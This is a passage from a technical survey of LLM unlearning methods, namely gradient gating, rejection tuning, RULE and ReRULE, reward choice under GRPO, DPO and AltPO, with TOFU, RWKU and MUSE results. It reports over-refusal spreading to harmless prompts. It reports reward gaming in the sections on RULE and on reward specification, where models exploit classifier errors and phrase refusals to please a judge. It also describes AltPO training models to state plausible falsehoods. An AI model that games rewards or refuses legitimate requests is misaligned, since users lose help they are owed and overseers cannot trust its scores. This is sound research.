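In the GPT-Neo test, UNDIAL with $\gamma = 3$ cut the extraction of memorised text by nearly half, with a repetition score of 0.010 and a MAUVE of 0.674. NPO had about the same MAUVE (0.685) at that level of suppression. At stronger settings, NPO's MAUVE dropped to 0.026, while UNDIAL with $\gamma = 10$ suppressed more and still scored 0.450. At $\gamma = 10$, UNDIAL's repetition stayed below that of the original model, but perplexity rose from 17 to 66, so the text got worse in other ways. UNDIAL also steers the model towards its second most likely word, which may lead to a paraphrase of what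 it should suppress.

Li and colleagues address that problem by pushing down the model's other likely answers along with the target. The word-by-word version of their method applies part of the downward push to the most likely words at each position. If half of the push went to A and B in the case with the unlikely target, A's logit would rise by 0.27 instead of 0.60. A second version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. On the TOFU task with 20 authors, it scored 0.63 on a combined measure of utility and fluency with the 1-billion-weight Llama, against 0.58 for NPO and 0.71 for the original model. With 8 billion weights, it scored only slightly higher than NPO, 0.71 against 0.70.

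This is nearly the reverse of the inverted hinge loss, which raises the probability of the most likely alternative token, and both papers report better results than older methods. Unlike plain gradient ascent, both methods give some control over where the probability goes.

### Gradient gating

Another approach is to stop pushing once a word or answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model already finds improbable but that still produce large updates. Mouiche and Bahi weaken such updates with a gate, a number between zero and one that multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss:

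$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words. At $s = 0.5$ the gate is practically 1, so it has almost no effect. At $s = 0.10$ it is 0.5, and as $s$ approaches zero it falls to 0.007. The gate depends on how unlikely the answer is now, while NPO's weight depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen from its original value.

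With the gate, the preferred answer's log-probability on the smallest Pythia model rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and that of unrelated answers fell by 1.4 instead of 27.6. The preferred answer became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included models of up to 7 billion weights. Ren had proposed a different remedy, fine-tuning on the rejected answers first so that they are no longer improbable, but it made no difference to the preferred answer when tested. The log-probability still fell by 12.2.

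These are tests of preference training, so the benefit may not carry over fully to unlearning. A second version of the gate depends on an answer's least likely words and never falls below 0.44, so it can cut the push by only about half. It still did slightly better for the preferred answer, with a rise of 1.3, so weakening the push is probably not the whole explanation. Mouiche and Bahi note that the gate also makes the loss level off later, so the model keeps learning the preferred answer for longer. Gradient ascent and NPO have no preferred answer to learn, so a gate could only limit the damage they do.

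## Rejection tuning: training the model to say it does not know

Rejection tuning trains the model to give a refusal, and the true answer loses probability only because the refusal gains it. Gradient ascent and NPO instead lower the answer's probability directly, without specifying what the model should say in its place.

### The procedure

Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, tested an early version on quiz questions, with a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The method has four steps:

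1. Collect questions that ask for the information. Ishibashi and Shimodaira chose five answers to suppress at a time and took 16 questions for each. If the answer is Rudyard Kipling, one question is "Who wrote the poem 'If'?" In RWKU, the original model generates the questions.
2. Replace every answer with a refusal. Ishibashi and Shimodaira tried several phrases, including "I cannot provide an answer", and found that "I don't know" worked best. Maini and colleagues used 100 versions of "I do not know the answer".
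3. Add other questions with their correct answers as a retain set. This step is optional, and Jin and colleagues left it out. Ishibashi and Shimodaira got the best results with 85 retain questions for every 15 refusals.
4. Fine-tune in the ordinary way, so that the prediction loss on the new answers falls.

With a retain set, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = L(S_F^{\text{idk}}) + L(S_R)$$

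where $L$ is the average prediction loss, $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the set of forget prompts with refusals as answers, and $S_R$ is the retain set. The suppressed answers appear nowhere in the formula.

### One method, many names

Maini and colleagues call this method "preference optimization" in TOFU because DPO inspired it, but their loss is the plain supervised loss above, with no rejected answer or reference model. They also tried the real DPO loss and found it unstable and hard to optimise. Scores for TOFU's "PO" baseline in later papers are therefore evidence about fine-tuning on refusals, not about preference methods.

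Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the clearer name "IDK Fine-tune" and list DPO separately. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) shortens this to "IDK", but its formula covers only the refusals, with no retain loss, so two results under that name may come from different training. The abbreviation RT is more confusing, because Jin and colleagues use it for rejection tuning and Zhang and colleagues use it for the retain loss.

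### Why the training is stable

Rejection tuning is ordinary training, so its loss can't fall below zero and its updates shrink as the model learns to refuse, whereas the updates in gradient ascent don't shrink as the model loses the knowledge.

The training also has a grammatical sentence as its target, so however far it goes, it moves the model towards "I do not know the answer" rather than towards the next most likely word.

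Ishibashi and Shimodaira measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after suppression. Gradient ascent raised LLaMA's perplexity to 6.8, while the original and rejection-tuned models were all between 5.0 and 5.1. Jin and colleagues found that rejection tuning was the steadiest method when they suppressed knowledge about up to 50 people at once, whereas gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people.

A bounded loss doesn't guarantee steady progress, though. In TOFU, during rejection tuning with a retain loss, model utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then utility recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss.

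### Why the fact can survive

If a true answer starts "Stephen King published several novels as", rejection tuning teaches the model to begin with "I" instead, which makes "Stephen" less likely. The rest of the training text is the rest of the refusal. It never contains "Stephen King published several novels as", so nothing directly teaches the model to avoid "Richard Bachman" after those words.

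Suppose training cuts the probability of the first token in a 50-token answer from 0.9 to 0.001. The whole answer is 900 times less likely, and a user who asks the question will almost certainly get a refusal. But the average log-probability per token has fallen by only 0.14, which lowers the length-adjusted probability by about 13 per cent.

This matters for TOFU's forget quality, which depends on how probable the right answer is compared with wrong ones. TOFU's wrong answers mostly share their opening with the right one and differ only in the key detail. If training makes every answer with that opening 900 times less likely, the comparison hardly changes, and the model can refuse every question and still score badly for forgetting. (Training also changes weights that the later positions use, so the real effect will be less clean than this.)

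The RWKU results look much like what this account predicts. After rejection tuning, Llama 3 revealed little when asked direct questions (a score of 13.4, down from 76.4) but still filled in most of the blanks in sentences about the same people (72.7, down from 85.9). Its prediction loss on passages about them did not rise. The model had learned to refuse prompts containing a question mark and a name, but had not been trained to refuse prompts without a question.

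Training on more kinds of prompt, as the reinforcement learning method below does, may extend the suppression to them. That would make the suppression harder to get around, but it wouldn't remove the knowledge.

### Refusals spread to other questions

A model trained only on refusals gets no examples of questions it should answer. When Ishibashi and Shimodaira ran their method without the retain questions, accuracy on other quiz questions fell from 49.9 to 11.8 per cent for LLaMA and from 17.3 to 2.4 per cent for GPT-J. In RWKU, which also had no retain set, the score on questions about neighbouring facts dropped from 85.3 to 45.6.

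With retain questions in the training mix, LLaMA refused 10.2 per cent of other questions, but its accuracy on them was practically unchanged at 49.8 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 50.1 to 40.0 per cent, so in total, refusals replaced wrong answers. Some right answers may still have become refusals if the extra practice on quiz questions produced enough new right answers to offset them.

That is a better result than others have had. Yuan and colleagues find that the usual retain loss and KL penalty don't stop models from becoming "overly ignorant", and they add an answer preservation loss to protect answers to retain questions.

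The last-layer formula from the previous section explains why refusals spread. Ordinary training on a token $t$, in a context that the model summarises as $h$, changes the logits in another context $h'$ by

$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(h \cdot h')\,(e_t - p)$$

This is the gradient ascent formula with its sign reversed. Here $t$ is "I", the first word of the refusal. The more similarly the model represents the second question and the forget prompt, the more likely it becomes to begin its reply to the second question with "I". For example, "What pseudonym has Stephen King published under?" and the same question about J. K. Rowling differ only in the name.

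Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied this spread in safety training, where models learn to refuse harmful requests and then also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How to kill a python process". They use a fuller version of the formula that covers all the weights:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the refusal training, $x'$ is some other prompt, and $K$ measures how far an update for one also moves the model's output on the other. Like the account above, their analysis concerns only the first token of the reply, since it largely settles whether the model refuses.

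They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3 model, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but the models also rejected over 20 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. In the early and middle part of training, the smallest model had about a 10 per cent probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The measured similarity between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to refuse without teaching them to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

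This applies to rejection tuning only by analogy, but the problem may well be harder there, because two questions about novelists don't differ in what the user wants the way a harmful request and a harmless one do.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues add a stage before the refusal training. It pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, so that an update for one affects the other less. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. However, the harmless prompts for this stage come from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four provide fairer evidence.

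*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question to estimate how well the model knows the subject, then encourages it to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the subject well. Those refusals are true, and the model can learn to connect them with its own uncertainty. Rejection tuning, by contrast, teaches the model to say "I don't know" about facts it knows well, so the model has to use the subject of the question, rather than its uncertainty, to decide when to refuse.

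### Is a constant refusal a loss of fluency?

If a model answers ten questions about Stephen King with "I do not know the answer", the replies are identical, but each one is fluent and does not repeat itself. Each still scores low on n-gram entropy because it is short. Training on 100 different refusals may not make the replies much more varied, since a model that always outputs the most likely word will tend to repeat the same few phrases.

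So a model that answers every forget prompt with a refusal becomes less useful but stays fluent. In *RULE*, a judging model scored Llama 3's replies to forget prompts after refusal training alone, giving them 90.7 out of 100 for readability and only 34.8 for helpfulness.

Fluency suffers when the refusal doesn't fit the prompt. Ishibashi and Shimodaira asked a rejection-tuned LLaMA to finish sentences about Julius Caesar, whom it was supposed to forget. After a description that ended "His name is", the model wrote "? I don't know." After "the Queen of Egypt, who was", it wrote "called?" Training on questions had apparently taught it to turn statements into questions before replying. It did this even with the last wife of the emperor Claudius, whom it was supposed to remember, and wrote "? Agrippina." These are only a few printed samples, but perplexity on Wikipedia text would not have revealed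 the errors.

The other problem is that the model may fail at everyday requests. Refusing to write an email is a failure even if the refusal is grammatical, and so is writing two lines when the user wanted a page. Jin and colleagues suspect that training a model only on a stock refusal harms its general ability to generate text, which would fit rejection tuning's low fluency score on RWKU. But that score doesn't show whether the model refused, answered too briefly or wrote broken text.

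### RULE: rewarding refusals in the right place

The method in *RULE* is meant to keep the refusals but stop them from spreading. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The method starts with a short round of rejection tuning, which the paper calls rejection steering. The original model almost never refuses, so without this step nearly all its replies would get the same low score and training would have nothing to reinforce. The second stage mixes forget prompts with boundary prompts. GPT-4o-mini makes each boundary prompt by rewriting a forget prompt to be about another well-known person, for example by replacing Stephen King with J. K. Rowling. Both stages use little data, and the second takes about half an hour on four GPUs for each person to be forgotten.

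The reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two branches:

$$r = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,[\,y \text{ is a refusal}\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,y \text{ names the target}\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is a forget prompt} \\[4pt] \tfrac12\,[\,y \text{ is not a refusal}\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,y \text{ resembles the original answer}\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is a boundary prompt} \end{cases}$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A response counts as a refusal if it matches any of a list of text patterns, such as "don't know" and "not sure".

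On a question about Stephen King, "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" scores 1 and a bare "I don't know" scores 0.5. "Stephen King published as Richard Bachman" also scores 0.5, because it names the target. "I don't know much about Stephen King, but he published as Richard Bachman" would score 1, because the reward doesn't check whether the answer reveals the suppressed fact. The reward still seems to work because the first stage has already made plain refusals common, so the model learns to give those before it happens on answers that claim ignorance and still reveal the fact.

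The main version uses an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt it compares the rewards of a group of replies, and the weight on reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all the replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

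Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, later extended the method as ReRULE. These are the results for both on RWKU, with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model:

| | Original model | Rejection steering only | RULE | ReRULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score (lower is better) | 76.9 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 24.2 |
| Neighbour score | 87.6 | 77.4 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| Readability | 94.0 | 90.7 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
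| Helpfulness | 26.4 | 34.8 | 71.9 | 56.3 |
| Truthfulness | 91.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Naturalness (average of the three marks) | 70.6 | 73.4 | 89.1 | 82.1 |

The last four rows are a judging model's scores for replies to forget prompts. RULE suppresses far more than rejection steering does, and its fill-in-the-blank score falls to 28.0, largely closing the gap that ordinary rejection tuning leaves. This is probably because half of the forget prompts in its second stage are sentences with blanks. On everyday requests, RULE's n-gram entropy is slightly higher than the original model's, whereas rejection tuning lowers it.

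Most of the rise in naturalness from 73.4 to 89.1 comes from helpfulness. The judge's instructions give "I don't know." as an example of a reply that deserves 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" as one that deserves 5. The reward is higher when a reply names the target, so it trains the model to write the kind of refusal that the judge is instructed to score highly. Users may well prefer such refusals too, but a large part of the gain is a change of phrasing. The judge also gave full marks for truthfulness to "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", from a model that had been answering questions about King shortly before.

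RULE doesn't fix over-refusal either. Its neighbour score is 14 points below the original model's and slightly below that of rejection steering alone. This may be partly because the boundary prompts train the model to keep answering questions about other celebrities, while RWKU's neighbour questions are about things close to the target, such as who acted in the film of *The Shining*.

The boundary prompts are still essential. When the researchers replaced them with questions about other people from RWKU's forget set, the neighbour score fell to 23.6 and naturalness to 25.4, which they describe as a collapse into universal refusal. Without the first stage, the forget score stayed at 71.4, which means the model had hardly learned to refuse.

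### ReRULE: replaying the hard cases

ReRULE reduces wasted training in RULE's second stage. Many prompts soon get uniformly good replies, which provide no training signal under the GRPO formula. Others, often close to the boundary, keep getting poor replies, which RULE uses once and discards. ReRULE stores groups of replies whose average reward is below a threshold and trains on them again later. It weights each stored reply by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to the model that wrote it. This adds 5 to 11 per cent to the training time.

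On RWKU, forgetting improves but naturalness falls, and the neighbour score barely changes. The main result is on MUSE-Books, where a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights must suppress *Harry Potter*. Pang and colleagues report that the score for retained knowledge rose from 46.3 with RULE to 56.2 with ReRULE. But *RULE* itself reports 55.6 on what appears to be the same measure, so most of the improvement may come from a weak rerun of RULE. Replay also made little difference on TOFU's smallest task, which Pang and colleagues expected because the task has few hard cases.

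### Similar scores, different behaviour

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, held the GRPO training fixed and changed only the reward. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. In their view the best reply to a forget prompt is often neither the fact nor a refusal, but useful information about the wider subject. They compared four rewards:

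- The lexical reward is 1 if the reply contains none of a list of words connected with the target, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward adds a bonus to the lexical one if a classifier finds that the reply is not a refusal.
- The rubric reward comes from a judging model, which looks for useful general information that gives nothing away about the target.
- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of how likely the reply is to be a refusal.

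Before GRPO, most runs included a short round of fine-tuning on general answers, for the same reason that RULE starts with refusals. Without it, the larger models nearly always gave the specific fact, so their answers varied too little to reward.

A second judging model then labelled replies to prompts that the training had not used. For the 3-billion-weight model, these are the median shares of replies with each label:

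| Reward | Useful general answer | Reveals the fact | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Anti-refusal | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Rubric | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusal | 7% | 0% | 100% |

One reply can have several labels. The rate of refusal or avoidance is high under the rubric reward mostly because the model talked about a related subject instead, which it was rewarded for doing.

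All four models improved on RWKU's forget score, which runs from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.32 with the lexical reward, 0.26 with the refusal reward and 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward. The lexical-reward model had the largest fall but still revealed the fact in a third of its replies. The refusal-reward model's score fell only 0.04 more than the anti-refusal model's, although the first refused everything and the second nearly always gave a general answer, leaking the fact in almost half of its replies. There was one training run per person, so small differences in score between the rewards may be noise, but the differences in behaviour are far too large for that.

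Models can also learn to refuse when refusal is not the training target. With the lexical reward, the two smallest models refused or avoided the topic in about 98 per cent of replies, presumably because refusing is the easiest way to avoid a list of forbidden words. At 7 billion weights the figure was only 18 per cent, and half the replies revealed the fact. Some models also learned to exploit the classifier's errors. Under the anti-refusal reward, without the initial fine-tuning, they sometimes produced general remarks about AI policy that the classifier did not count as refusals. Under the refusal reward, a few of the largest models wrote terse fragments that it classed as refusals.

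With the refusal reward, the 3-billion-weight model scored 6.17 for fluency on RWKU's everyday requests, against 6.92 with the lexical reward and 7.05 with the anti-refusal reward. Balbastre and colleagues consider this consistent with shorter, more cautious replies. The runs differed only in their reward, so the gap is fairly good evidence that learning to refuse lowers n-gram entropy even without the runaway updates that make gradient ascent repeat words.

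## Direct preference optimisation: training the model to prefer another answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers the probability of the true answer and raises that of a replacement answer in the same update. It therefore trains directly against the true answer, as gradient ascent does, while also giving the model a readable answer to learn, as rejection tuning does. How well this works depends heavily on the replacement answer.

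### The loss and where it comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method to train assistants on human judgements. The older way of doing this has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best possible outcome of the second stage has a known form:

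$$p(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\; p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid q)\; e^{R(q,a)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $Z(q)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(q)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$R(q,a) = \beta \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

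A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that a person prefers answer $a_w$ to answer $a_l$ at $\sigma(R_w - R_l)$. Since $Z(q)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. That leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l)\big]$$

The ratio $r_w$ is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its original one, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Write $G = \log r_w - \log r_l$ for the gap that training has opened between them. The function $\sigma$ turns $\beta G$ into a number between zero and one, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to one. At the start both ratios are 1, so the gap is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. (Apart from a factor of $1/\beta$, this is the loss from which Zhang and colleagues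 derived NPO.)

### How the push fades

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\sigma(-\beta G)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_w \mid q) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_l \mid q)\big)\big]$$

The inner bracket raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one with equal force. The factor $\sigma(-\beta G)$ sets how strong that force is, and it shrinks as the gap widens:

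| Gap $G$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

NPO's push also fades as the true answer becomes less likely, but DPO's push depends on the probability of the replacement as well. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the true answer $e^{20}$ times less likely. NPO's push is then at 24 per cent of its initial strength, whatever happens to the replacement. DPO's push is also at 24 per cent if the replacement's probability has not changed. It is at only 4 per cent if the replacement has become $e^{20}$ times more likely, and still at 54 per cent if the replacement has become $e^{10}$ times less likely.

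Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this factor, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other with constant weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so "when" must have been extremely likely at each step. Every training pair included a readable preferred answer, but this wasn't enough to keep the model's text readable. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to lowering the other answer's probability without limit.

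### From human judgements to suppression

In suppression, the true answer is the rejected one and a replacement is the preferred one. Most versions add a retain loss.

When DPO is trained on human judgements, people sometimes disagree about which answer is better, so the model's implied preferences match theirs at a finite gap between the two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this, in which DPO increases the model's preference for an answer as long as the answer's real chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. When DPO is used to suppress knowledge, the replacement answer is always the preferred one. The implied chance can approach one but never reach it, so the gap keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training lasts.

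The replacement answer may also be text that the model would hardly ever have written. Rafailov and colleagues normally use pairs of answers that the reference model produced. When they can't, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers to make it more likely to write them. Developers who suppress knowledge with stock refusals usually skip this fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of replacement answer

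RWKU uses fabricated descriptions, the false biographies mentioned earlier. They give the model many examples of connected prose, but the examples contain made-up claims about real people. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained to invent facts about some people also makes things up about people it should still know. RWKU's lack of a retain set would make this worse.

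The second option is to use a refusal, such as "I don't know", as the preferred answer. Mekala and colleagues call this IdkPO, and other papers call it IdkDPO. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats it as an extension of rejection tuning. The model learns to say it doesn't know, and this also spreads to unrelated questions. In the TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models trained with DPO answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

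DPO with a refusal can also leave much of the true answer likely. A refusal starts out very unlikely. If training raises its probability by a factor of $e^{30}$, that alone opens a gap of 30, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the push on both answers falls to a tenth of its initial strength. By then, the true answer may have lost little probability beyond its first few words. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results on TOFU that fit this. After DPO, the model's replies to forget prompts overlapped less with the true answers than after gradient ascent or NPO, but the true answers still had a probability score of 84 out of 100, against about 10 for the other two methods.

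Later work has tried to write better refusals. According to *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), the TRU method uses structured refusals to control which questions the model declines. The same paper points out that choosing a replacement answer specifies what the model should write but not which of its weights change to produce it.

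The third option is a set of plausible alternatives that the model writes itself. Mekala and colleagues propose this method under the name AltPO (alternate preference optimisation). It trains the model to give an answer of the right type with the wrong content, much as a retrained model would. Training on five alternatives that contradict each other also lowers its confidence in any one of them. However, the model now states falsehoods in fluent English. That is harmless for TOFU's invented authors, but much less so for a real person who has asked a company to delete personal data.

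### How AltPO works

For each question in the forget set, the model sees the question, the true answer and an instruction to write another version with plausible facts that change the details. It does this five times at temperature 1, so that the versions vary. One TOFU question asks what the parents of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, do for a living. In the true answer the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. The alternatives include a florist and a renowned chef, a dentist and a financial advisor, and an audiologist and a veterinarian. (Two of the five alternatives are identical, so the variety is not perfect.)

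The true answer begins "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are distinguished", and one alternative begins "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are unique". The loss depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the identical words before "distinguished" and "unique" cancel out. After that, the two sentences are worded similarly, and both include "her father working as a". The upward and downward pushes on those shared words should largely cancel, because the model is in a similar state when it predicts them. Most of the remaining push is on the words that differ, such as "florist" and "civil engineer". A refusal shares no words with the true answer, so DPO has to push down the whole true answer, including its grammar. Mekala and colleagues make the related, more general argument that learning refusals takes more drastic changes to the weights because refusals are so unlike the model's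 own answers.

They tested AltPO mainly on TOFU with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using three random seeds. Using five alternative answers per question makes the training data five times larger, so they made two passes over it instead of ten to match the compute used by other methods. For every method, they searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and weights for the retain loss.

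### Two ways to score replies to forget prompts

Mekala and colleagues noticed that some models scored well on both of TOFU's measures but still wrote nonsense about the forgotten authors, so they added two scores for the model's replies to forget prompts.

A publicly available gibberish classifier, based on the small language model DistilBERT, measures text cleanness by estimating the probability that each reply is not gibberish. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on these estimates, like the one forget quality uses on truth ratios, then checks whether the suppressed model's replies look as clean as a retrained model's. Another model's perplexity was considered as an alternative, but it rewarded repetition, as it did in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

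Forget utility is the share of replies that a judging model, GPT-4o mini, accepts. A reply fails if it is nonsensical or contradicts the question. Changing the person's name counts as a contradiction, so a fluent sentence about "Mohit Khasranav" fails when the question was about "Mohit Khasran". Forget utility is therefore broader than fluency. It doesn't favour alternative answers over refusals, because a coherent refusal and an invented fact both pass.

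### Results on TOFU

These are the results for forgetting 20 authors, or 10 per cent of the data. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Text cleanness | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
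| Gradient difference | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Gradient difference caused no loss of model utility, but only one in a hundred replies about the forgotten authors was acceptable. TOFU's own scores can't detect this failure. In one printed sample, the model began to give an author's name and then wrote "Liter" repeatedly.

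Plain gradient ascent produced the suppressed model with the highest forget utility, but that model had barely forgotten anything and had lost almost half of its model utility. Gradient ascent did not keep the text readable in other tests, where forget utility was 0.16 when the model had to forget ten authors and zero for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights.

NPO's two text scores are far apart. Its average cleanness was 0.72, so many of the replies the judge rejected were probably readable sentences that contradicted the question. Its forget utility is uncertain because Mekala and colleagues report 0.20 in their main results and 0.52 in their ablations, without explaining the difference. Both figures are well below AltPO's.

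IdkPO's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that preference methods preserve fluency. Although it uses the full DPO loss and has a short, grammatical refusal as its target, about a third of its replies failed. Asked about the profession of one author's father, the model wrote "hh alloof. hopefully." The failures occurred with the larger forget sets, and therefore with longer training. With only two authors to forget, every reply passed, though model utility fell to 0.52.

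On all three forget sets, AltPO's forget utility stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 and its forget quality was above 0.05. Mekala and colleagues found no nonsense in its replies and attribute the failures to small changes in names. With the Llama 3.2 model, its forget utility was again 0.86, against 0.63 for IdkPO and 0.26 for NPO. But the cleanness test easily distinguished AltPO's replies from a retrained model's, with a p-value of 0.00003, compared with 0.92 for the earlier model. This is an important exception to Mekala and colleagues' claim that all the trends carry over to Llama 3.2.

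### Does better tuning close the gap?

Mekala and colleagues chose each method's settings by forget quality and model utility alone. Neither score measures the text a model writes about the forgotten authors, so the search could easily have picked settings that ruin that text. AltPO still scored well on it with settings chosen this way, but NPO and IdkPO, which scored low, might do better with other settings.

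*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison led by two of the same researchers, suggests as much. Each method had 27 tuning runs on the 20-author task with a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion weights. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the gibberish classifier's rating of replies to forget prompts, and the researchers chose settings based on both utility and forgetting. NPO scored 0.99, AltPO and IdkDPO both 0.95, and gradient difference 0.79. NPO's score leaves little room for gibberish, but the classifier can't detect a changed name or an answer to a different question, and NPO had done much worse on the judge's test than on the classifier's.

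AltPO's lead in forgetting is also smaller than it looks. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reran AltPO and reports forget qualities of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.58 for forgetting 2, 10 and 20 authors, each the best of five seeds. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.71, 0.74 and 0.45, but these are averages over five seeds, a harder standard to meet than the best of five.

### What each half of the loss does

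AltPO's ablations are more informative than its ranking, because they take the method apart on the same task and model:

| Training on forget prompts | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer rejected, no preferred answer (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Alternatives preferred, nothing rejected | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on alternatives | $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
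| Alternatives raised and true answer lowered, constant force | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Both, with the DPO loss (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The model failed to forget when trained on the preferred answers alone, though its text stayed fluent. Training against the rejected answer alone made it forget, but about half of its replies were unacceptable. Combining the two gave a forget quality of 0.74 and a forget utility of 0.88. At least on this benchmark, the preferred answers keep the text readable, and training against the true answer causes the forgetting.

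Learning five false answers doesn't displace the true one, because ordinary training on "florist" lowers the logit of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. Once the true answer, "civil", is down to 1 per cent, further training barely lowers its logit, and it may still be a thousand times more likely than "plumber". Forget quality compares the true answer with wrong answers that the model has not practised, and the true answer is still much more likely than those.

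The fourth row is the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues repeated in a new setting. It uses the same preferred and rejected answers as AltPO but no fading factor, and forget utility dropped to 0.49. The classifier's cleanness score was only 0.50, so much of the model's text was gibberish. With a single alternative per question, the same loss kept forget utility at 0.90, but forget quality was only 0.00001.

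Forget quality also depended on the number of alternatives. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own replies. This fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten, compared with 0.89 for a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They welcome the fall because software could filter out low-confidence answers before a user sees them. But somebody checking for signs of suppression could also notice that the model's confidence is lower than the retrained model's.

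The alternative answers can come from a model other than the one being trained to forget. When a Llama 2 model that had not been trained on TOFU generated them, forget quality was 0.71 and forget utility 0.94. Using such a model avoids the risk that a model trained on the facts will include some of them in answers meant to be false.

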